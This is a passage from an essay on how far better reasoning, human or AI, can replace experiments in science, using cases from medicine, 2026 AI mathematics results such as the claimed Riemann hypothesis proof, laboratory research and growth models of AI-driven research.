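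Slow thinking explains only part of that delay. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA, but they had no way to tell what the repeats were for. The clue was that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which nobody could see until biologists had sequenced enough viruses. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found the match in 2003 by searching a database. Journals rejected his paper, and it didn't appear until 2005. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that bacteria use the system against viruses, and further experiments led to gene editing in 2012. A better reasoner might have saved several years, but probably not most of the 25 between noticing the repeats and gene editing.

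### Heart drugs that increased deaths

Medical trials have shown that doctors can harm patients by trusting a chain of reasoning that nobody has tested as a whole. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared these drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

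The drugs affected the heartbeat as doctors expected, but they more than doubled the death rate. Doctors knew that such drugs could sometimes cause dangerous rhythms, so an ideal reasoner would have been less confident than they were. But it could hardly have worked out from the published evidence whether the benefit outweighed this risk. One unpublished trial contained a warning. Around 1980, British researchers gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to about 50 patients and a placebo to about as many. Nine patients died on the drug and one on the placebo. The researchers attributed the difference to chance, and after the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, they didn't publish the results until 1993.

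Sometimes the published evidence is enough to answer a question, but nobody combines it. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots in heart attacks. By 1973 the first eight trials, with 2,432 patients, were enough to show that the drug saved lives. Researchers then enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, which hardly changed the estimated benefit. Better reasoning could have replaced most of that new data, and patients could have received an effective treatment years earlier.

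The same method failed for magnesium. When researchers pooled the early trials in heart attack patients, magnesium also seemed to save many lives, but in 1995 a trial with 58,000 patients found no benefit. The early trials were small, and small trials that find nothing often go unpublished. A careful reasoner would allow for unpublished results, but can only guess how many there are.

Counting all the drugs that companies test in people avoids relying on famous cases. Each drug has a plausible reason to work and has passed laboratory and animal tests, yet only about one in ten reaches the market. Some fail for commercial reasons, but most fail because they don't work well enough or aren't safe.

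Companies can improve these odds with data that already exist. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics supports the idea behind it, for example because people with a natural mutation in the drug's target rarely get the disease. If this raised the success rate from 10% to 26%, a company would need about four candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. Each candidate would still need the same years of trials.

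### How much experience do people and machines need?

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on little text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

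The comparison is unfair to the machine in some ways. The child also sees and touches things, and has a brain that evolution shaped for learning. Llama 3 learned many languages from its text, along with some law, chemistry and programming. The BabyLM contest compares the two more fairly. In 2023, its best entries trained on 100 million words and did better on its language tests than some models trained on trillions. They partly made up for the small amount of text by training on it many times. Under Solomonoff's bound, an ideal learner could need less data than either a child or a machine, but nobody knows how much less.

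Computing also replaced experience in video games. In 2015 a DeepMind program learned to play dozens of Atari games, but it practised each for the equivalent of 38 days, while the human testers it competed with had about two hours. Six years later, a program called EfficientZero beat the human score on more than half of 26 games after only two hours of play on each, a nearly 500-fold reduction in practice. It built its own model of each game and used it to plan ahead, so it did much more computing for each minute of play.

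ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how quickly a player can learn a new game. It gives players simple puzzle games without stating the rules or the goal, and scores them on how many actions they need compared with people. A system that solves every level as efficiently as the human baseline scores 100%.

| System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30% |
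| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard setup | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

The Opus scores come from NVIDIA (2026), which built software around the model to manage its memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score, for a setup in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. EconoTimes (2026) reports the 99.9% score, which Astra reached with a provider adapter, a setup tailored to one company's models. The latest score comes from Faisal (2026), whose *ARC Prize 2026* covers the foundation's results of 4 December.

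Much of the difference between setups seems to come from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. A player who forgets why he made his last move will waste many actions, even if he is a good learner.

With a good memory, the best systems now learn these simple games from as few actions as people do. Faisal also reports that the winning score in the foundation's contest on ARC-AGI-2, an older test of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. These tests measure only the last stage of learning. People already have years of experience when they start a new game, and models have been trained on trillions of words, so a high score doesn't mean that machines need as little data as people overall. But a scientist using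 a trained model cares mostly about how much new data it needs, which the games do measure.

### Models trained only on old books

A learner that needs few examples might still be unable to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier, an idea they credit to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Language models learn from human writing, in which ideas such as force and cause already have names. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They say it seems highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

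If the barrier exists, machines will have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the world, which would limit their progress to the pace of experiments. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems might still go far beyond human level by working together. The thought experiment applies to people too, since no human reader in 1680 could have deduced relativity from a library. Discovering it took more than two centuries and the work of people with telescopes, batteries and magnets.

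Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer test in February 2026: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects today's language models to fail. He thinks they have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are fast mastering deduction (working out the consequences of what is known), but lack abduction (proposing new explanations). In his view, Einstein needed abduction because he had too little data to find the theory by induction.

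Researchers have to train such models from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern model to answer as if it lived in the past doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that led to modern physics. Zhang Jiaxin describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), a 2026 article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. When Hla described how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Mostly it failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

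That failure is weak evidence about the abstraction barrier, because the model is tiny. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, reports that the model was trained on 22 billion tokens of text, about 1/700 of what Llama 3 had. The model's one near miss is weak evidence too, because Hla knew which observations had overturned the old physics and trained the model to reason about them. Einstein and Max Planck had to decide for themselves which odd results deserved years of work.

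A larger model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language invented some 60 years later, after seeing a few examples. It solved some problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This required some grasp of what it means to reverse a process, but it is much easier than discovering relativity.

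Software that converts scans of old pages into text makes many mistakes, and these errors make these models worse than their size suggests. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Information from after a model's cutoff date can also leak into its training. Talkie was supposed to have no information from after 1930, but it had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. If a model ever produces relativity, researchers will have to rule out that the theory was in its training data.

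Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That version of ChatGPT couldn't have discovered relativity, even with modern textbooks to learn from. Until models can learn more from less text, nobody can run Hassabis's test with a model as capable as today's best.

Zhang also reports an experiment that tests the barrier without old books. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned useful patterns but not the law of gravity. Instead, it had a different law for each planetary system, and all of them were wrong. Kepler's and Newton's successors would have considered one simple law for every system the goal. However, when an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the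 mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called it a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. He added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

Game-playing programs provide the clearest evidence that machines can form concepts people don't have. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules alone, without human games. Researchers later extracted unfamiliar strategic ideas from it and taught them to four grandmasters, who all then did better on test positions. AlphaZero could test strategies quickly, playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours.

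## Working science: mathematics compared with laboratory research

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory to prove a theorem, so Kelly's complaint about thinkism hardly applies to mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in hours or days, while a biologist may wait years to learn whether a drug works. In 2026 the leading AI models came into heavy use in both mathematics and laboratory science, which makes the year a rough natural experiment. If progress everywhere were limited by a lack of good reasoning, both kinds of science should have sped up.

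### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of *n* points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. If you shrink the grid so that a distance of √65 becomes one unit, each point away from the edges has 16 neighbours one unit away instead of four, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. That makes about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give still more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

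OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, *n* points can be arranged to give at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The result concerns extremely large numbers. Even with 10¹⁰⁰ points, *n*^0.014 is only about 25, and the old grid does far better.

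The points of Erdős's grid represent the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and so more differences of length one. A Gaussian integer has two coordinates, *a* and *b*. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and the other mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof, identifies one new idea in it, which was to let the number of coordinates grow without limit.

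Specialists in number theory already knew the tools that OpenAI's model used. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model invented nothing fundamentally new. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI's advantage is that it can keep working on difficult material for longer without getting overwhelmed. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in this branch of geometry had thought about the problem. But most of them expected Erdős's conjecture to be true, so they had little reason to spend years on an elaborate attempt to disprove it. They had the data and concepts they needed, but were below the peak here because of where they looked and how long they persisted.

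The discovery does not seem to have been a fluke of one model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and carries partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. Without internet access, the system reached the same central approach after 15 rounds, though its developers chose the problem after learning that an AI had solved it.

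### A counterexample three lines long

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that take several numbers and return just as many, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map always gives different outputs for two different inputs that are very close together, it gives different outputs for any two different inputs. Mathematicians proposed many proofs, all of them wrong.

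In July 2026 an AI model, Claude Fable, helped find a map in three dimensions that breaks the rule. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in three lines. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), which a reader can check by hand. To show that the map never folds, you calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which is always −2. The determinant of a map this complicated could have contained 1,329 other terms, but all of them cancel. That is far more conditions than the map has coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with proof software in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

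Mathematicians soon found a simpler explanation. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been the linear expression you started with, so three different inputs give the same output. If you change the starting expressions slightly, the factors change only slightly, and you can still tell which is which. Nearby inputs therefore never give the same output. The rest of the construction reduces this to three dimensions.

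People missed this counterexample for 87 years, although once it was found they could check it in minutes and explain it within days. That is strong evidence that the search for such examples can be improved. It is weaker evidence about building theories, because one lucky example can refute a general claim without anyone understanding the subject better. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

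### How much speed was left to find?

The Fourier transform converts *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of *n* frequencies. Each strength depends on every sample, so calculating all the strengths directly takes about *n*² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits the problem into two halves and combines their answers in about *n* steps. You can repeat the split log₂ *n* times, so the total is about *n* log *n* steps. Nobody improved on that rate for six decades, and many people thought it was the best possible.

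In October 2026, OpenAI found an algorithm that beat the fast Fourier transform (FFT), although *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes it as faster only in a very theoretical sense. On 24 November, OpenAI settled how much further the algorithm could be improved. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that even the best possible method needs about *n*√(log *n*) operations, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of log *n*. The result covers methods that work by repeatedly forming weighted sums of two values, which is the standard way to measure how much computation such calculations need.

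This is a rare case where we can measure how far people were from the peak. Cooley and Tukey had left very little for a better reasoner to find. For a million samples, log₂ *n* is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, their 1965 method is about 50,000 times faster than direct calculation, and a perfect method would be only about 4.5 times faster again.

Fourier transforms also speed up multiplication. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) shows how, using 1234 × 5678. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other, and adding the products that belong in the same column, gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying then gives 7,006,652. This method takes 16 single-digit multiplications, and that count grows as the square of the number of digits. After a Fourier transform of both numbers, each value in one needs to be multiplied by only one value in the other, and a reverse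 transform then recovers the column totals.

In 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes at least about *n*² steps, and a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, refuted him within a week. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps to about *n* log *n*. Most experts thought this was the limit until OpenAI's model beat it. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that a machine can now do the problem-solving part of mathematical research far better than any human.

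| Task | Direct method | Best human method | AI method | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of *n* samples | *n*² | *n* log *n* | *n*√(log *n*) | *n*√(log *n*) |
| Multiplying *n*-digit numbers | *n*² | *n* log *n* | *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) | *n* (to read the digits) |
| Multiplying *n* × *n* grids of numbers | *n*³ | *n*^2.3713 | *n*^2.25 | *n*^2.25 |

For the last task, many experts were confident that the true exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised that AI could prove any minimum above 2, since he had expected that to be nearly as hard as P versus NP. Experts had therefore wrongly thought that people had reached the limit for multiplying numbers, and had overestimated how much the multiplication of grids of numbers could be improved.

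Vitalik calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", meaning their constant factors are so large that they save no time on any problem of practical size. An engineer today would still pick the ones humans designed. So people were below the theoretical peak on these tasks, though they may have been very close to the best achievable in practice.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, there would be about 50,849,000 primes below a billion. The true count is 50,847,534, about 1,700 fewer. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this difference never gets much bigger than the square root of the range, which is about 32,000 here.

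The final progress on the Riemann hypothesis was quick. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That week, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. By October, AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says forecasters still expected a full proof around 2035. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof he had found with Claude.

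The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument against fixed logical rules. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 19 months to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs come with a proof that they can't accept a false argument.

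Human mathematicians tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis before an AI did, so they were clearly below the best possible reasoner. How far below depends on how short a proof can be. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. A proof of a few hundred pages would mean that people mainly failed to search in the right place, as with the Jacobian conjecture. If every proof needs tens of thousands of pages, the obstacle was probably how much one person can keep in mind.

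As Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, nobody, including Alpöge, can currently explain the whole proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks mathematicians will need years to work out the ideas for themselves. If they never do, the proof would be the first real example of the kind of truth McGinn thought might be closed to us. It is much too early to call it one, because nobody has yet tried to write the proof for human readers.

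People also disagree about how much of the achievement was Claude's. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that AI could have done it alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta* magazine's contrast between this proof and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus is probably right about this proof. But Alpöge had the same brain before Claude existed, so his role doesn't suggest that mathematicians were near the peak of intelligence without machines.

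AI companies choose which successes to announce, so the famous results may come from problems that happened to suit machines. That was a reasonable suspicion about the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved during a test on a collection of Erdős's questions. It is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis because, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, people had for decades named it in advance as the mathematical result that would show AI had become dangerously capable.

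### Ideas waiting for a test

The past year has been different for laboratory scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech released in September 2026. The researchers surveyed 637 scientists, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, and listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

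AI can speed up a laboratory even while its backlog grows. Suppose a group used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten. If it now has fifteen ideas and tests twelve, its backlog grows by three a month even though it does 20% more experiments. The survey also can't show what would have happened without AI, since money, equipment and staff changed over the same two years. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. Nearly half of those surveyed used it intensively in their research, and only 7% used it rarely or never.

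Scientists are probably better at reporting what they are waiting for than at judging how much faster they work, so the shift in the bottleneck is probably the more trustworthy finding. But more than half of them didn't report such a shift, so for many researchers the slowest step hasn't changed.

Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who led the study, told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. He contrasts a proof, which can be verified using formal rules, with a prediction about what a protein does, which someone has to test in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck, and calls it the biggest question for science funders.

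A laboratory whose equipment is fully booked could still benefit from better reasoning about what to test. If a group can run ten experiments a month and one idea in ten works, it makes one discovery a month on average. Having twice as many ideas of the same quality would not increase that rate, but choosing ideas with a one-in-five chance of working would double it with the same equipment. The survey counted the ideas waiting to be tested, and that count is little evidence of their quality.

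### Proteins, robots and new drugs

In protein design, choosing better candidates can reduce the number of laboratory tests needed. Many medicines work by sticking to one particular protein in the body. OpenAI's models designed proteins to do this, and in November 2026 the company reported that about 11% bound their targets in laboratory tests. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a laboratory would need to test only 26 to have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89²⁶), and it could test them all at once.

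In 2022 the leading group in the field, at the University of Washington, was making tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually far fewer than 1% worked. A year later, 19% of the designs from its new program, RFdiffusion, worked on a handful of targets. So the big improvement came before OpenAI's result, and from a program trained on the shapes of known proteins. The targets differed, so 11% and 19% don't show which method is better. In both cases, thinking replaced most of the experiments at one stage of the work. But besides binding to its target, a drug must reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, do no serious harm and make the patient better.

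Robots might run the remaining experiments faster. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which software chose recipes for new solid materials and robots mixed, heated and X-rayed the powders. The team reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified because their atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. Automating an experiment saves little time if a person still has to check the software's interpretation of the results.

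James Zou, who builds AI-run virtual laboratories at Stanford University, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing robotic laboratories can be too expensive for most groups.

So far, AI seems to have helped drug designers more with chemistry than with understanding disease. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-designed drugs that had finished trials in people. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, a much better rate than usual. In the second phase, which looks for signs that the drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. Ten trials are too few to settle the question, since this result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. But the pattern makes sense, because software can learn which molecules are likely to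 be toxic from measurements of huge numbers of them, and it has far less data on what cures people.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for development, and then more than four years to get results from a small trial. In that 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 people, so the drug still needs a much larger trial.

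Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with computer simulation and machine learning, has advanced further. Its owner, Takeda, reported success in two large final-stage trials in December 2025. Another company's approved drug already acted on the same protein, so the biology was unusually well understood, and the software helped chemists design a better molecule.

### Trials or instruments?

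Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for more and cheaper clinical trials, argues that trials and the rules around them determine how fast medicine advances. Covid vaccines support her case. Moderna and its government partners settled on their vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days.

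Those eleven months were also far shorter than the decade or so a vaccine usually takes, partly because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. This shows that rules or a shortage of money can cause much of the usual delay, and people can change both. But the trial was also faster because the virus was spreading so widely. Moderna enrolled 30,000 people and needed only 196 of them to fall ill before it could compare the vaccine with the placebo, which happened within months. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would take longer because it must wait for healthy people to decline.

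Alex Plesa says the constraint comes earlier, in the instruments scientists use to observe living things. The CRISPR delay fits his view, since biologists couldn't tell what the repeats were for until they had sequenced enough viruses. Better instruments can also shorten trials. In early trials of HIV drugs, researchers had to count how many patients fell ill or died. In the 1990s new blood tests could measure the amount of virus directly, and regulators began accepting a fall in it as evidence that a drug worked, so trials could produce a usable answer in about 24 weeks.

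So Teslo and Plesa may both be right about the same delay. A quick measurement shortens a trial only if regulators accept it, and they should accept it only if it reliably predicts how patients will do. Extra heartbeats were quick to measure, but the drugs that suppressed them more than doubled the death rate. Researchers learned that the amount of HIV in the blood was a good predictor by comparing it with what later happened to patients. An excellent reasoner could suggest better measurements, but would need results from many patients to know which to trust.

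### Other reasons for the gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Quick, easy checking can help during research, because a scientist can discard wrong answers at once. It can also help during training, because companies improve their models by letting them attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the attempts that a checker marks as correct. Mathematics and programming supply many such problems, but a biology laboratory supplies few, and slowly.

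The best way to close the gap depends on its cause. If models reason badly about biology because they have had too little practice, better training could help even without faster laboratories. If they already reason well but have to wait for results, better training couldn't help much. A 2024 experiment led by Xiaoliang Luo favours the second explanation. The researchers took summaries of recent neuroscience studies, changed the results in a copy of each, and asked people and language models which version was real. Neuroscientists chose correctly 63% of the time and the models 81%. But recognising a plausible result is easier than thinking of a worthwhile experiment, so models might still need much more practice at thinking of experiments.

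Mathematics offers some evidence that checking matters during research. Aaronson observes that several AI results without a Lean certificate had been retracted, while none with one had needed to be. The same kinds of models produced both, so their mathematical ability doesn't fully explain the difference. The difference could still partly reflect which results people choose to formalise, since a wrong proof never receives a certificate.

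Some of the contrast is only a difference in how long results take to appear. A theorem that an AI proved in October 2026 was public that month. If a model had produced an equally good idea for a drug on the same day, the decisive trial would probably not finish until the 2030s. Counting only results finished in 2026 will therefore understate AI's effect on laboratory science, though patients still have to wait for the drug.

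Drug companies may also have left less for a clever newcomer to find. They spend more than $200 billion a year on research, far more than anyone spends on pure mathematics, and the number of new drugs per dollar had been falling for decades before language models existed. By contrast, at most a few hundred people had ever worked seriously on some of the mathematical problems that AI solved.

Opinions about AI's limits also go out of date quickly in fields where results come quickly. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued in August that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, but by October Harvey was writing the opposite. A similar prediction about curing dementia may take ten years to test.

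## Growth models: when experiments hold back AI research

AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. But training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it. If better thinking could replace many of these experiments, the effects might be larger than in any other science, because AI research can produce AI systems that are better at doing AI research. Economists and AI forecasters have built mathematical models to work out how far this feedback loop could go.

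### Good's argument and Jones's equation

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He called the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge quotes his forecast that the machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

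Good gave a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but he didn't say by how much or how quickly. If each improvement were half as big as the one before, they would add up to no more than twice the first. He also treated machine design as purely intellectual work, although engineers have to build and test what they design.

Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

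increase in *A* per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves by the time technology is four times better. Jones concluded that steady growth requires ever more researchers, and that a growing population had supplied them.

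*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how many more researchers it takes to sustain the same rate of progress. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The pattern holds for crop yields and for progress against cancer and heart disease. In the US economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of about 41.

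The usual reply is that AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down from 11.25. At that rate, people could run 18 times as many copies of a given model after about 15 months, while the chip industry took about 40 years to expand its research that much.

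If AI did all the research, *L* would equal computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software. If *A* is that efficiency, it also enters Jones's equation through *L*, which raises its exponent from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. Growth then accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, because each improvement adds more research than the next improvement needs.

Whether this happens depends on the field. The number of researchers needed to keep doubling chip density rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, or about 15% with each doubling. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, their supply would easily keep up. But the productivity of the whole US economy has risen only three- or fourfold since the 1930s, so keeping growth steady would have taken roughly six to ten times as much research for each doubling. A loop that only doubled the number of researchers each time would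 slow down.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which seems to favour an intelligence explosion. However, those researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year, so some of the progress attributed to their thinking may have come from the extra experiments.

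### A million researchers at once

Jones's equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

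Researchers can't skip these rounds by trying every possible AI model at once and keeping the best. Trammell calculates that for models with ten trillion settings, even if each could only be on or off, just storing all the possible models would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to use early results to decide what to try next.

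Large groups also need people or programs to divide up the work and combine the results. Copies of an AI should do this more easily than humans, but they tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the loop accelerates as the older models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but says hardly anyone has studied these rates. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI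 agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

### When can thinking replace experiments?

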